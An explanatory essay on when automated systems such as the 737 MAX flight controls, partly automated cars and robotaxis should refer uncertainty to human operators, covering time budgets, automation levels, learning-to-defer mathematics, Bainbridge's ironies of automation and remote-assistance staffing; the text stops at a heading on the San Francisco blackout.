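# When automated safety-critical systems refer uncertainty to a human who is too slow or not there

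## Why automated systems refer uncertainty to people, and how much time that takes

Automated systems in transport, medicine and industry handle routine conditions themselves and refer problems they cannot resolve to a person. An autopilot that loses reliable speed readings disconnects and leaves the pilots to fly, and a partly automated car sounds a warning for the driver to take over steering. The operator is the person who must then resolve the problem, whether in the cockpit, at the wheel or in a remote control room. A handover is the transfer of the decision or of control to the operator. This arrangement works if the operator is present, free and quick enough. Engineers and regulators have proposed competing approaches for when one of those conditions is not met.

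The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed the following March, the gap was about 59 degrees. Both figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The two crashes killed 346 people. On each flight, the two readings could not both be right, but the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function that pushes the nose down when the angle grows too steep, used only the faulty sensor and repeatedly moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail nose-down.

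When two of its readings contradict each other, a system can tell the pilots and let them resolve the disagreement, act on one reading, or stop. Boeing had intended a message alerting pilots to the disagreement to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). The original MCAS acted on one reading and relied on the crew to intervene if that reading was false. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the repaired software compares the sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables the whole Speed Trim System, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight and informs the crew.

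The designers can let MCAS stop because the aircraft flies safely without it. The FAA's rules require a function to keep working after any single failure if safe flight always depends on it, but allow other functions to stop. A car at motorway speed cannot stop steering in this way, because it needs steering to stay safe.

### Where the doubt comes from

Specialists do not agree on what uncertainty is. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who work on software that reconfigures itself while it runs. Of 53 respondents, 25 defined uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the system or its surroundings, and 11 as unpredictable situations during operation. Asking what would resolve the uncertainty is more useful than defining it when deciding whether to call a person.

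Taking more measurements resolves a noisy reading, but that takes time, and a person looking at the same fluctuating number has no advantage over the software. An ambiguous classification is a better reason to ask a person. If a camera image fits a cardboard box and a concrete block about equally well, a person may know at a glance which it is. When two sensors conflict, looking at them longer doesn't reveal which one has failed, so someone has to find an independent third source. The first officer of the Lion Air flight did this when he asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later for its speed.

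The hardest source of doubt is a situation that the designers did not foresee and that no training example resembles, because the software may be unable to detect that anything is wrong. If it detects nothing, it sends the operator no request, however good the operator is. In *Safe AI*, for example, Rueß and Burton (2022) trace a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode to a rare combination of a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car.

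Rueß and Burton also draw a distinction that applies to all these cases. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random effects, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more information. Calling an operator is one way to get that information, so it helps only when the uncertainty is at least partly epistemic and the operator knows or can see something that is not available to the machine. Rueß and Burton also list the operator as a source of uncertainty, because designers cannot be sure that a responsible human will be able to take over effectively when needed.

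### Leaving the rest to operators

According to the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018), designers of critical systems conventionally analyse potentially dangerous situations in advance and leave those the system can't cope with to human operators. For the situations it can cope with, they assume the worst case and add spare capacity, which makes the product expensive. They leave the rest to people because of a widely shared judgement that computers handle well-defined tasks better than people do but uncertain situations worse.

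Human-factors researchers call one version of this practice "leftover" allocation: designers automate every function they can and give people whatever remains, without considering what people are like (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). A more considerate approach compares the abilities of people and machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts drew up the best-known comparison in 1951, listing improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgement as human strengths and quick response to control signals as a machine strength. Referring unresolved cases to an operator makes use of human judgement, but it may not work because the operator has to respond at a speed at which, according to Fitts's list, machines do better.

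Automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983).

Sifakis thinks that the practice fails on roads. Even if a car needed no more automation than an aircraft, its surroundings are too open for anyone to list all the bad situations beforehand, so the set of situations left to the operator has no clear boundary. Rueß and Burton also object that traditional safety engineering ultimately relies on a responsible human as the fallback, while an automatic emergency brake has to work faster than any human can react.

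The 737 MAX accidents suggest that the problem affects aircraft as well as road vehicles. Boeing's safety assessment assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that the pilot would act immediately to relieve abnormal control forces. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but without the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off, so its test pilots faced a simpler problem than the airline crews did. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, another crew handled the same sensor error in the same aircraft by cutting out the electric trim after several nose-down movements, then flew on and landed. But the design could not guarantee that every crew would do so soon enough. The FAA later required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how promptly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

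### The time budget

The time budget runs from the first sign of doubt to the last moment when an action can still prevent harm. In that time, the system has to notice the doubt and alert the operator, who has to understand the situation, decide and act. The machine then needs time to respond physically, and the longer this takes, the earlier that last moment comes. Response time here means the time from the request to the operator's effective action, including the time needed to understand the situation.

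Take a car that travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and detects something ambiguous 150 metres ahead. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration: 900 / 12, or 75 metres. The other 75 metres are available for everything else, and the car covers them in 2.5 seconds. In general, for distance *d*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*:

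time budget = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

The first term is the time to reach the object at constant speed, here 5 seconds. The second is the reduction for braking, here 2.5 seconds, which leaves the operator a budget of 2.5 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the budget falls to 1.25 seconds. If the car first detects the object at 100 metres on a dry road, the budget is about 0.8 seconds. At 20 m/s, with the original distance and a dry road, it is 5.8 seconds, more than twice as long as in the original case.

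Any time the software takes to confirm its uncertainty leaves the operator less time to respond. If it takes one second, the car travels 30 metres and the operator has 1.5 seconds left to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and move a foot. Waiting for confirmation may therefore delay the alert too long, but alerting the operator to every momentary uncertainty will cause constant interruptions.

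An automated system can take precautions while it waits for a person to respond. If the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment the uncertainty arises, it must brake fully after about 4.4 seconds instead of 2.5. This gives the person almost two more seconds to think, and the gentle braking is easy to undo. However, it disrupts the traffic behind and assumes that slowing down is harmless, which is true more often for a car than for an aircraft.

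Pilots can have just as little time. According to Inagaki, if an engine fails during the take-off roll, they have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abandon the take-off and, if necessary, pull back the throttles. The standard rule is to stop below a speed calculated for that take-off and continue above it, which settles most of the decision in advance. Pilots still need time to understand what is happening, and the alert may be false.

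### How a human answer fails

The most obvious failure is responding too late, even if the response is correct. On the Ethiopian flight, recorder data indicate that the crew moved the switches that cut out the electric trim, as the procedure prescribes. By then the stabiliser had moved, the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold level flight.

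In other cases nobody is there to answer. A driver may have fallen asleep or lost consciousness, or a remote operator may have lost the data link. Even a working link may be slow, because most communication protocols in large networks give no firm guarantee of delivery time. Sifakis (2018) counted this among the main obstacles to networked autonomous systems. Sometimes only part of the crew is present. In 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the measured speeds disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its *Final Report* (2012) that the two co-pilots at the controls did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* states that the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a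 minute after the disconnection, before the captain returned.

The remaining failure is overload, in which an operator who is present and willing receives too many requests to handle. On the 737 MAX accident flights, one bad sensor simultaneously set off a vibrating control column and warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that this combination did not prompt the crews to start the right procedure immediately. Designers can reduce the demands on the operator. Some aircraft, for example, hold back the engine-fire bell during take-off until they have climbed to, say, 400 feet, because an earlier alarm would do more harm than good. But the number of alarms is only part of the difficulty. In a 1988 passage quoted by Inagaki, the engineer William Rouse observed that when people most need an automated aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting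 with the aid".

When one operator serves many machines, a request may have to wait until the operator is free. Suppose 40 vehicles each send a request once every four hours, and each request takes two minutes to handle. The operator is busy for only 20 minutes of each hour, but if requests arrive at random, one in three will come while the operator is occupied. For a vehicle that needs an answer within 2.5 seconds, that wait is as bad as having no operator. Real requests are also likely to cluster, since a storm or a closed road affects many vehicles at once.

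### What happens if nobody answers

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale that sorts systems by how much they leave to a person. Inagaki reproduces a simplified version with ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, from a full set down to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human objects within a limited time. From level 7 up, it acts first and informs the human afterwards or not at all, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

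The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the problem of the missing operator because it determines which mistake the system risks when nobody replies. At level 5 the system acts only if the operator consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes. The two can produce identical behaviour as long as the operator answers in time. If the driver in the example is asleep, a level 5 car does not brake for the ambiguous object and drives into whatever is there. A level 6 car brakes at the end of its 2.5 seconds, and if the object is an empty plastic bag, it makes an unnecessary emergency stop in traffic.

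A veto period has to fit within the time budget. If it lasts only half a second, no driver can use it, and the system in practice operates at level 7, even if its documentation gives a different level. A veto also has to stay in effect after the person uses it. Pilots could stop or reverse the original MCAS with their trim switches, but if the false reading persisted, it moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. On the Lion Air flight, the crew countered it more than 20 times in about six minutes.

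Working systems differ in whether they need a person's approval to act. In one mode of the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the weapon process runs automatically but an operator must press the fire button. In another, the system defends the ship without intervention, because an operator might not finish the required actions in time. An automatic ground-collision system for combat aircraft first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot does not respond, which Inagaki places at level 6. He also reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor, which he and two colleagues published in 2001. Giving the operator a veto led to the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. The result indicates that the fastest arrangement need not be the least taxing, but because the operators were modelled, it is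 better evidence about the structure of the task than about how real crews behave.

For cars, the engineering body SAE defines a separate scale, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed under certain conditions while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the system monitors the road and the driver may look away, but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. At Level 4, the car drives itself within limited areas or circumstances and must reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, without relying on a person. The level therefore indicates who, if anyone, is available to take over and how ready that person is likely to be. A Level 2 driver who supervises properly has already seen the object 150 metres ahead when the alert sounds, whereas a Level 3 driver may have to put down a telephone and find the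 object within the same 2.5 seconds.

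## The case for asking a human expert

The main argument for asking an operator is that the operator knows things the machine cannot measure. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg give an example from air traffic control in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*. They imagine a future system that keeps aircraft apart by itself and has to deal with two aircraft at the same altitude whose paths will cross too closely. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but that would bring it too close to the neighbouring controller's airspace. A human controller would judge whether the neighbour was likely to mind, and call to ask. The software can estimate that the neighbour would probably agree, but it has neither the authority nor the means to get permission.

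Much of what experts know has never been written down, which makes it hard to program. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in their literature review, *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, that uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate. But experienced people can still reach a good enough decision using rules of thumb, past cases and intuition, so several researchers conclude that the greater the uncertainty, the stronger the reason to keep a person involved. According to the review, automated systems also cope badly with fast-changing situations and with tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another. The work it cites for this dates from 2009, long before today's AI models, and the review is about office and laboratory work rather than emergencies.

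Some supporters base their case on responsibility rather than accuracy. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people remain responsible for what a system does even while the automation is in control, so they must always be able to take full control. This argument would still apply if the machine were as accurate as the operator, and it resembles the reasoning behind legal duties of human oversight. But being responsible doesn't give the operator more time to respond.

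*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that in many complex tasks a slight delay is worth a higher success rate, especially if the machine asks a person only at critical points. It accepts the usual objection, that people slow everything down, for some time-critical applications. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other physical machines, recommends that people handle ambiguity, authorisation, the choice of how to recover from a fault, and high-consequence decisions that leave them enough time. It recommends automatic protection against collisions and loss of balance, because people react too slowly.

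### The false alarm of 1983

The standard example of a person rightly doubting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that monitored early-warning satellites. Relations with the West were tense. The United States was openly planning to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*), and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. An alarm sounded, and the system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov was supposed to alert his superiors.

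Petrov thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, according to Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), which draws on Petrov's interviews with the Washington Post and the BBC. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016). He decided that the alarm was false. In Sweeney's account, Petrov did not notify his superiors, while in other accounts he telephoned them to report a false alarm. He could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would already have landed. An investigation found that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

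Petrov's reasons all came from outside the satellite data, which is why supporters of human judgement cite him. Not all of them needed a person, since software could have compared the satellites with the radar, much as the repaired MCAS compares its two sensors. It is harder to program an understanding of how wars begin. Sweeney mentions a similar alarm from October 1960, when radar in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting the United Nations in New York at the time.

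One case cannot show how often operators judge correctly. No attack followed any of the Cold War's missile alarms, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have the same record as a wise one. If the United States had launched exactly five missiles, Petrov's main argument would have misled him. He also told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, so his case is weak evidence about operators in general. Russia Matters, a website on relations between Russia and the United States, notes that experts debate how close such episodes came to war. Petrov was also awake and at his post, with minutes to think, while the driver with a time budget of 2.5 seconds could not have reasoned as he did.

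### The mathematics of deferral

Deferral is a machine's choice to withhold its own answer on a case and ask a person. Because people are sometimes wrong and always cost something, a designer needs a rule for when to ask. The computer scientist C. K. Chow published the classic one, the reject rule, in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs *d*. If the machine's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 1 − *p* on average. The machine should therefore decline when

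1 − *p* > *d*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *d*.

If the penalty for declining is 0.05, for example, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 95%. The rule depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, it will answer many cases it should have declined. Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every refusal, no matter who takes over the case or how well that person will handle it.

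Learning to defer takes the expert's ability into account. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020. They trained the model and its deferral rule together, so that the model could concentrate on cases where the expert was weak. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, set out the loss that such a system tries to minimise. If the machine answers, it loses 1 for a mistake and nothing otherwise. If it defers, it pays a fee for asking, plus a penalty if the expert is wrong. When both kinds of mistake cost 1, the machine should defer on a case if

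*m* > *h* + *c*,

where *m* is the machine's probability of error on that case, *h* is the expert's and *c* is the fee. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition in words: asking an expert pays when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee.

A learning algorithm can't minimise this loss directly. It usually improves a model through many small adjustments, but a count of mistakes doesn't change until an adjustment is large enough to flip an answer. Mozannar and Sontag treated "ask the expert" as one more possible answer and replaced the count with a smooth function. They proved that minimising this function leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Standard versions of the method are trained on a fixed set of examples that includes every expert's answers, and they assume the same experts will be available whenever the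 system is used.

That assumption matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Take a machine that errs with probability 0.07 and an expert who errs with probability 0.02, and let asking cost 0.03, measured in units of one error. If the expert always answers, asking costs 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, which is less than 0.07, so it pays to ask. Now suppose that a share *q* of requests get no answer in time, and that the system then uses the machine's guess. The fee is due either way, because the request has already used up time and attention. The expected cost of asking becomes

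0.03 + 0.02(1 − *q*) + 0.07*q* = 0.05 + 0.05*q*.

At *q* = 0.4 this equals 0.07, so asking only breaks even when 40% of requests go unanswered. Above that share, the system does better by never asking. In general, the break-even share is 1 − *c*/(*m* − *h*).

The result depends on what happens during the wait. Suppose the machine could have acted well at first but has fewer options by the time it stops waiting for the expert, so that its late guess is wrong with probability 0.12. The expected loss from asking is then 0.05 + 0.10*q*, and asking breaks even when just 20% of requests go unanswered. And if time pressure raises the expert's error probability from 0.02 to 0.04, asking breaks even only when every request gets an answer.

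These figures are averages, and a system that can tell hard cases from easy ones should not ask about every case. On an ambiguous case where the machine errs with probability 0.30 and the expert with probability 0.10, asking is the better choice unless more than 85% of requests go unanswered. The case for asking is therefore strongest where the expert is much more accurate than the machine, even if the expert often fails to respond.

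### Experts who are busy or away

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an expert is always free. It considers a language model that answers a stream of questions and can pass any of them to experts who work through a queue. Deferring a question incurs a fee and lengthens the wait for every question behind it. The longer the queue, the less accurate the model has to be for its own answer to be the better choice. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer.

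In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for asking, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts answered every question immediately, Chow's rule would apply, and the system should ask whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%. But in the main experiments, the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds. Under their formula, the threshold is then at most about 69%, even when no questions are waiting.

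The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, and it can check an answer only by sending the question to an expert. If it becomes confident too early, it stops asking and never receives the corrections that would show its mistake. Saketos and colleagues prevent this by assuming that the model is less accurate than it seems until enough expert answers have come back. The precaution matters most where the model's confidence is misleading. They had two models answer each of a set of medical examination questions 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. A system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of their best method.

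They assume that the experts are always right, and that a late answer carries a penalty but is as useful as a prompt one. Both assumptions favour asking. In an emergency, though, an answer that arrives after the available time has run out is useless.

Dang and colleagues consider experts, such as clinicians on shifts, who are not always available and whose accuracy may change as they tire. Their method chooses only among the experts available at that moment and learns only from the option it picks. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the average gap between its performance and that of the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero over time. But the method relies on information about who is available before each choice, so it suits a hospital with a reliable rota better than a car whose driver is in the seat but asleep.

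### Bainbridge's objection

The deferral formulas take the expert's error rate as given, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself makes the expert worse. She was writing mainly about chemical plants, power stations and similar operations. When designers automate whatever they can, the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the hardest jobs and loses the easy ones that used to provide practice.

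Manual skills fade when operators don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge wrote that a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching the automation may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet an operator who has to take over needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

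Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time and must act on minimal information. Catching up is part of the response time and once took up to half an hour, but the time budget may be only seconds.

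Bainbridge thought it impossible for operators to monitor an automated system constantly. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and uses more information than they do. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

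If Bainbridge is right, the expert's error probability in the worked example rises as the machine improves. A better machine refers fewer cases, so the expert gets less practice, and the cases it still refers are harder. An expert who erred with probability 0.02 when the system was new may err with probability 0.04 ten years later, and by then referring cases is no longer worthwhile, even if someone always answers.

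Later reviewers have mostly agreed that the problem persists. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for it in case studies from three domains and concluded, according to Nylin and colleagues, that at least some of the ironies remained unsolved. Nylin and colleagues report that Strauch reached much the same view in 2018 after reviewing incidents, mainly in aviation. But Strauch also pointed out that aviation had become safer overall as people learned to deal with the ironies. Accident reports show that operators do lose skill, but not how many emergencies they resolved without an accident.

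### Training, displays and active operators

As her first remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, by using a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a highly realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Training therefore costs more as automation improves, and may cost the most for systems that need human intervention least often.

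Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the objection to the remedies, arguing that training, procedures, design and further automation can each worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed, for example, that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to use their own judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation.

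Another reply is to show operators how uncertain the machine is before they have to intervene. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this in *Automation Transparency* with 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself on a motorway at 70 mph through changing fog while the participants did a visual search task on a tablet. One group had an ordinary dashboard, and a second group also saw an animated heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility fell. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

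At their closest to a collision, drivers with the display were on average 2.8 seconds from impact, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it. They also swerved less sharply. They first touched the controls after 2.1 seconds instead of 2.4, but this difference was not statistically significant. The display seems to have helped mainly by making drivers look at the road before the request came, so they could start making sense of the situation earlier.

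The display took up some of the drivers' attention. They reported more effort, completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and spent about 12% of the time before the request looking at the display. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep this up for long in a car that rarely fails. The experiment also favored the display, because its heartbeat followed the simulated fog exactly. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and a display that showed low uncertainty before a failure could make the driver less ready than no display at all.

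The remaining reply is to keep operators at work so that they never have to return from idleness. Irons and colleagues report evidence that people recover better from an automation failure if they have taken an active part in decisions. They also found that automating information gathering can improve a person's grasp of the situation, while automating decisions weakens it. This suggests having the machine collect and sort data and leaving more of the choices to the operator.

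Nylin and colleagues propose a different division of work in air traffic control. The automation separates the aircraft, while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. When the automation approaches a limit, it consults the controller early, at a time that suits the controller's workload, and asks for a decision instead of handing over the whole task. In the example of the crossing aircraft, the controller can reply until the last point at which a turn would still work. If no reply comes, a left turn is still possible, which lengthens the flight and wastes some fuel but does not endanger anyone. Nylin and colleagues developed the idea on this one case and scripted the aircraft's movements in a simulator, because no such automation exists. The design is promising, but the work does not measure how well controllers would perform with it.

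Keeping people active can also overload them. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. In a 1979 experiment, the computer took over decisions only when enough other tasks were waiting. The threshold was one task if the person was controlling manually and three if an autopilot was on. This arrangement, like the queue rule of Saketos and colleagues, relies less on people as they get busier.

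Bainbridge limited her remedies according to how quickly a failure develops. If the process can be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If there is less time, operators may gain enough time to think by using responses they have practised until they are automatic, and the machine can carry out any steps they don't have time for. For failures that develop within a few seconds and give no warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

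## The case for experts on call at a distance

Many of the problems that Bainbridge described arise when one person watches one machine that seldom needs help. Robotaxi companies instead keep a pool of operators in control rooms, who answer requests from any vehicle that needs help. The industry calls this remote assistance, and the operators advise the driverless vehicles but do not steer them. They don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, and they practise on real cases throughout a shift. One operator can also serve dozens of vehicles.

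In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works: Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which run or develop self-driving cars. Their letters and his office's subsequent report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, describe the practice in some detail, but nearly all of that detail comes from the companies themselves.

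### From the request to the advice

At Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the leading US robotaxi service, the driving software contacts a remote agent when it detects an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed confidently without help. The agents do not watch the cars for trouble. Aurora (2026) gave an unusual road closure as an example of what would make one of its trucks send a request.

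The software then sends a question, often with a proposed plan. Some questions need only a yes or no answer. In an example from Motional's letter, a car encounters unfamiliar traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a description of the situation with its plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blocked area.

Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is occupied or clean, and the harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate team of senior staff, all in the United States, deals with collisions and the police.

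Companies differ in what they show their agents. Amazon-owned Zoox shows its agents what the vehicle's sensors detect and the software's planned next action, and lets them hear the surroundings. Motional's agents can see data from the exterior cameras and sensors but have no view of the cabin.

The scene can change while the agent is thinking, so the driving software checks the advice against current sensor data and may follow, delay or reject it. Waymo's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the car moves on, the agent takes the next request, which may come from another city.

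Tesla lets its operators drive the car themselves, not just advise it, if everything else has failed. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. Waymo has a more restricted tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

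Remote help is not meant for emergencies. Waymo says its software avoids collisions on its own, and Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. The companies have the vehicle slow down or stop first, which gives the remote person much longer than 2.5 seconds to act, as long as the vehicle is not in anybody's way.

### Network delay and human delay

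A vehicle that requests help has to wait for both the network and the agent. Waymo reports that data takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a vehicle and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. The agent's part begins when the system assigns the request and ends when the agent has looked at the scene, made a decision and entered a reply. Waymo gives no exact figure for the whole exchange, saying only that it takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

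The companies told Markey's office the following about latency:

| Company | One-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 (median) | not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 (median) | not given |
| Nuro | 200 | not given |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | not given | not given |

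The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats this spread as a safety risk, arguing that every millisecond matters when a vehicle is suddenly in danger. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

The argument about milliseconds is strong for remote driving and weak for advice. The car in the earlier example, moving at 30 metres per second, covers 4.5 metres in 150 milliseconds, 7.5 metres in 250, and 300 metres in the ten seconds an agent might take to answer. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save 0.2 seconds on the round trip. The car had 2.5 seconds, so even with the faster connection, somebody who had never seen the scene would have only 2.2 seconds to read the question, study the pictures and reply. Latency matters more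 at Tesla, where a car under remote control at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but Tesla withheld its figures.

Distance also raises an objection about licensing. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American test. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in local US road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its US staff.

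### What the companies kept to themselves

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is not important for understanding how its software performs. It also said that the software resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. This is plausible, since a car that keeps moving while it waits will often get a better view, but nobody outside Waymo can check the claim without the figures it withholds. TÜV SÜD, a certification body, audited the programme's training and procedures in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that the programme follows the industry's recommended practice.

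Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car past an unusual stationary obstacle, and that the share is now about 6% after improvements to the software. These percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

Waymo's other numbers do limit how much help its cars can be receiving. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reports about 70 agents on duty at any time, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. If a request takes 20 seconds, they could handle about five per ride without ever pausing. This supports Waymo's claim that its agents are not secretly driving the cars, because there are far too few of them, but every ride could still involve several requests.

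### Why a shared pool fails all at once

Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, close to the ratio in the earlier example, where one operator served 40 vehicles and one request in three had to wait. If 70 such operators shared the requests of 2,800 vehicles, each would still be busy a third of the time, but a request would have to wait only if all 70 were busy at once. The chance of this is far below one in a billion if requests arrive independently.

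Sharing is therefore extremely effective in ordinary traffic, and it lets a company employ few people without noticeable delays. But the calculation fails when one event makes many vehicles ask at once. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles send a request at the same moment and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The agents then face 20,000 seconds of work, and 70 of them need

1,000 × 20 / 70 ≈ 286 seconds

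to clear it. The average vehicle waits about two and a half minutes for its answer, and the last ones wait nearly five, although every agent works at the usual speed and makes no mistakes. Clearing the same queue within a minute would take 334 agents, almost five times as many.

The order in which agents answer requests can make the delay worse. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that robotaxis waiting for help can block one another. If an agent first helps the car at the back of a line, that car still can't move. Smith suspects that companies often lack adequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than their staff can handle, and that delays can then keep growing beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

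Spare control rooms don't solve the problem of surges in demand. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the others take over its work, but a surge of requests reaches all of them at once. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which limits how many vehicles can request help. That helps only if Zoox reduces the fleet before the surge, because a car that has already stopped and requested help still needs a response.

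### The San Francisco blackout

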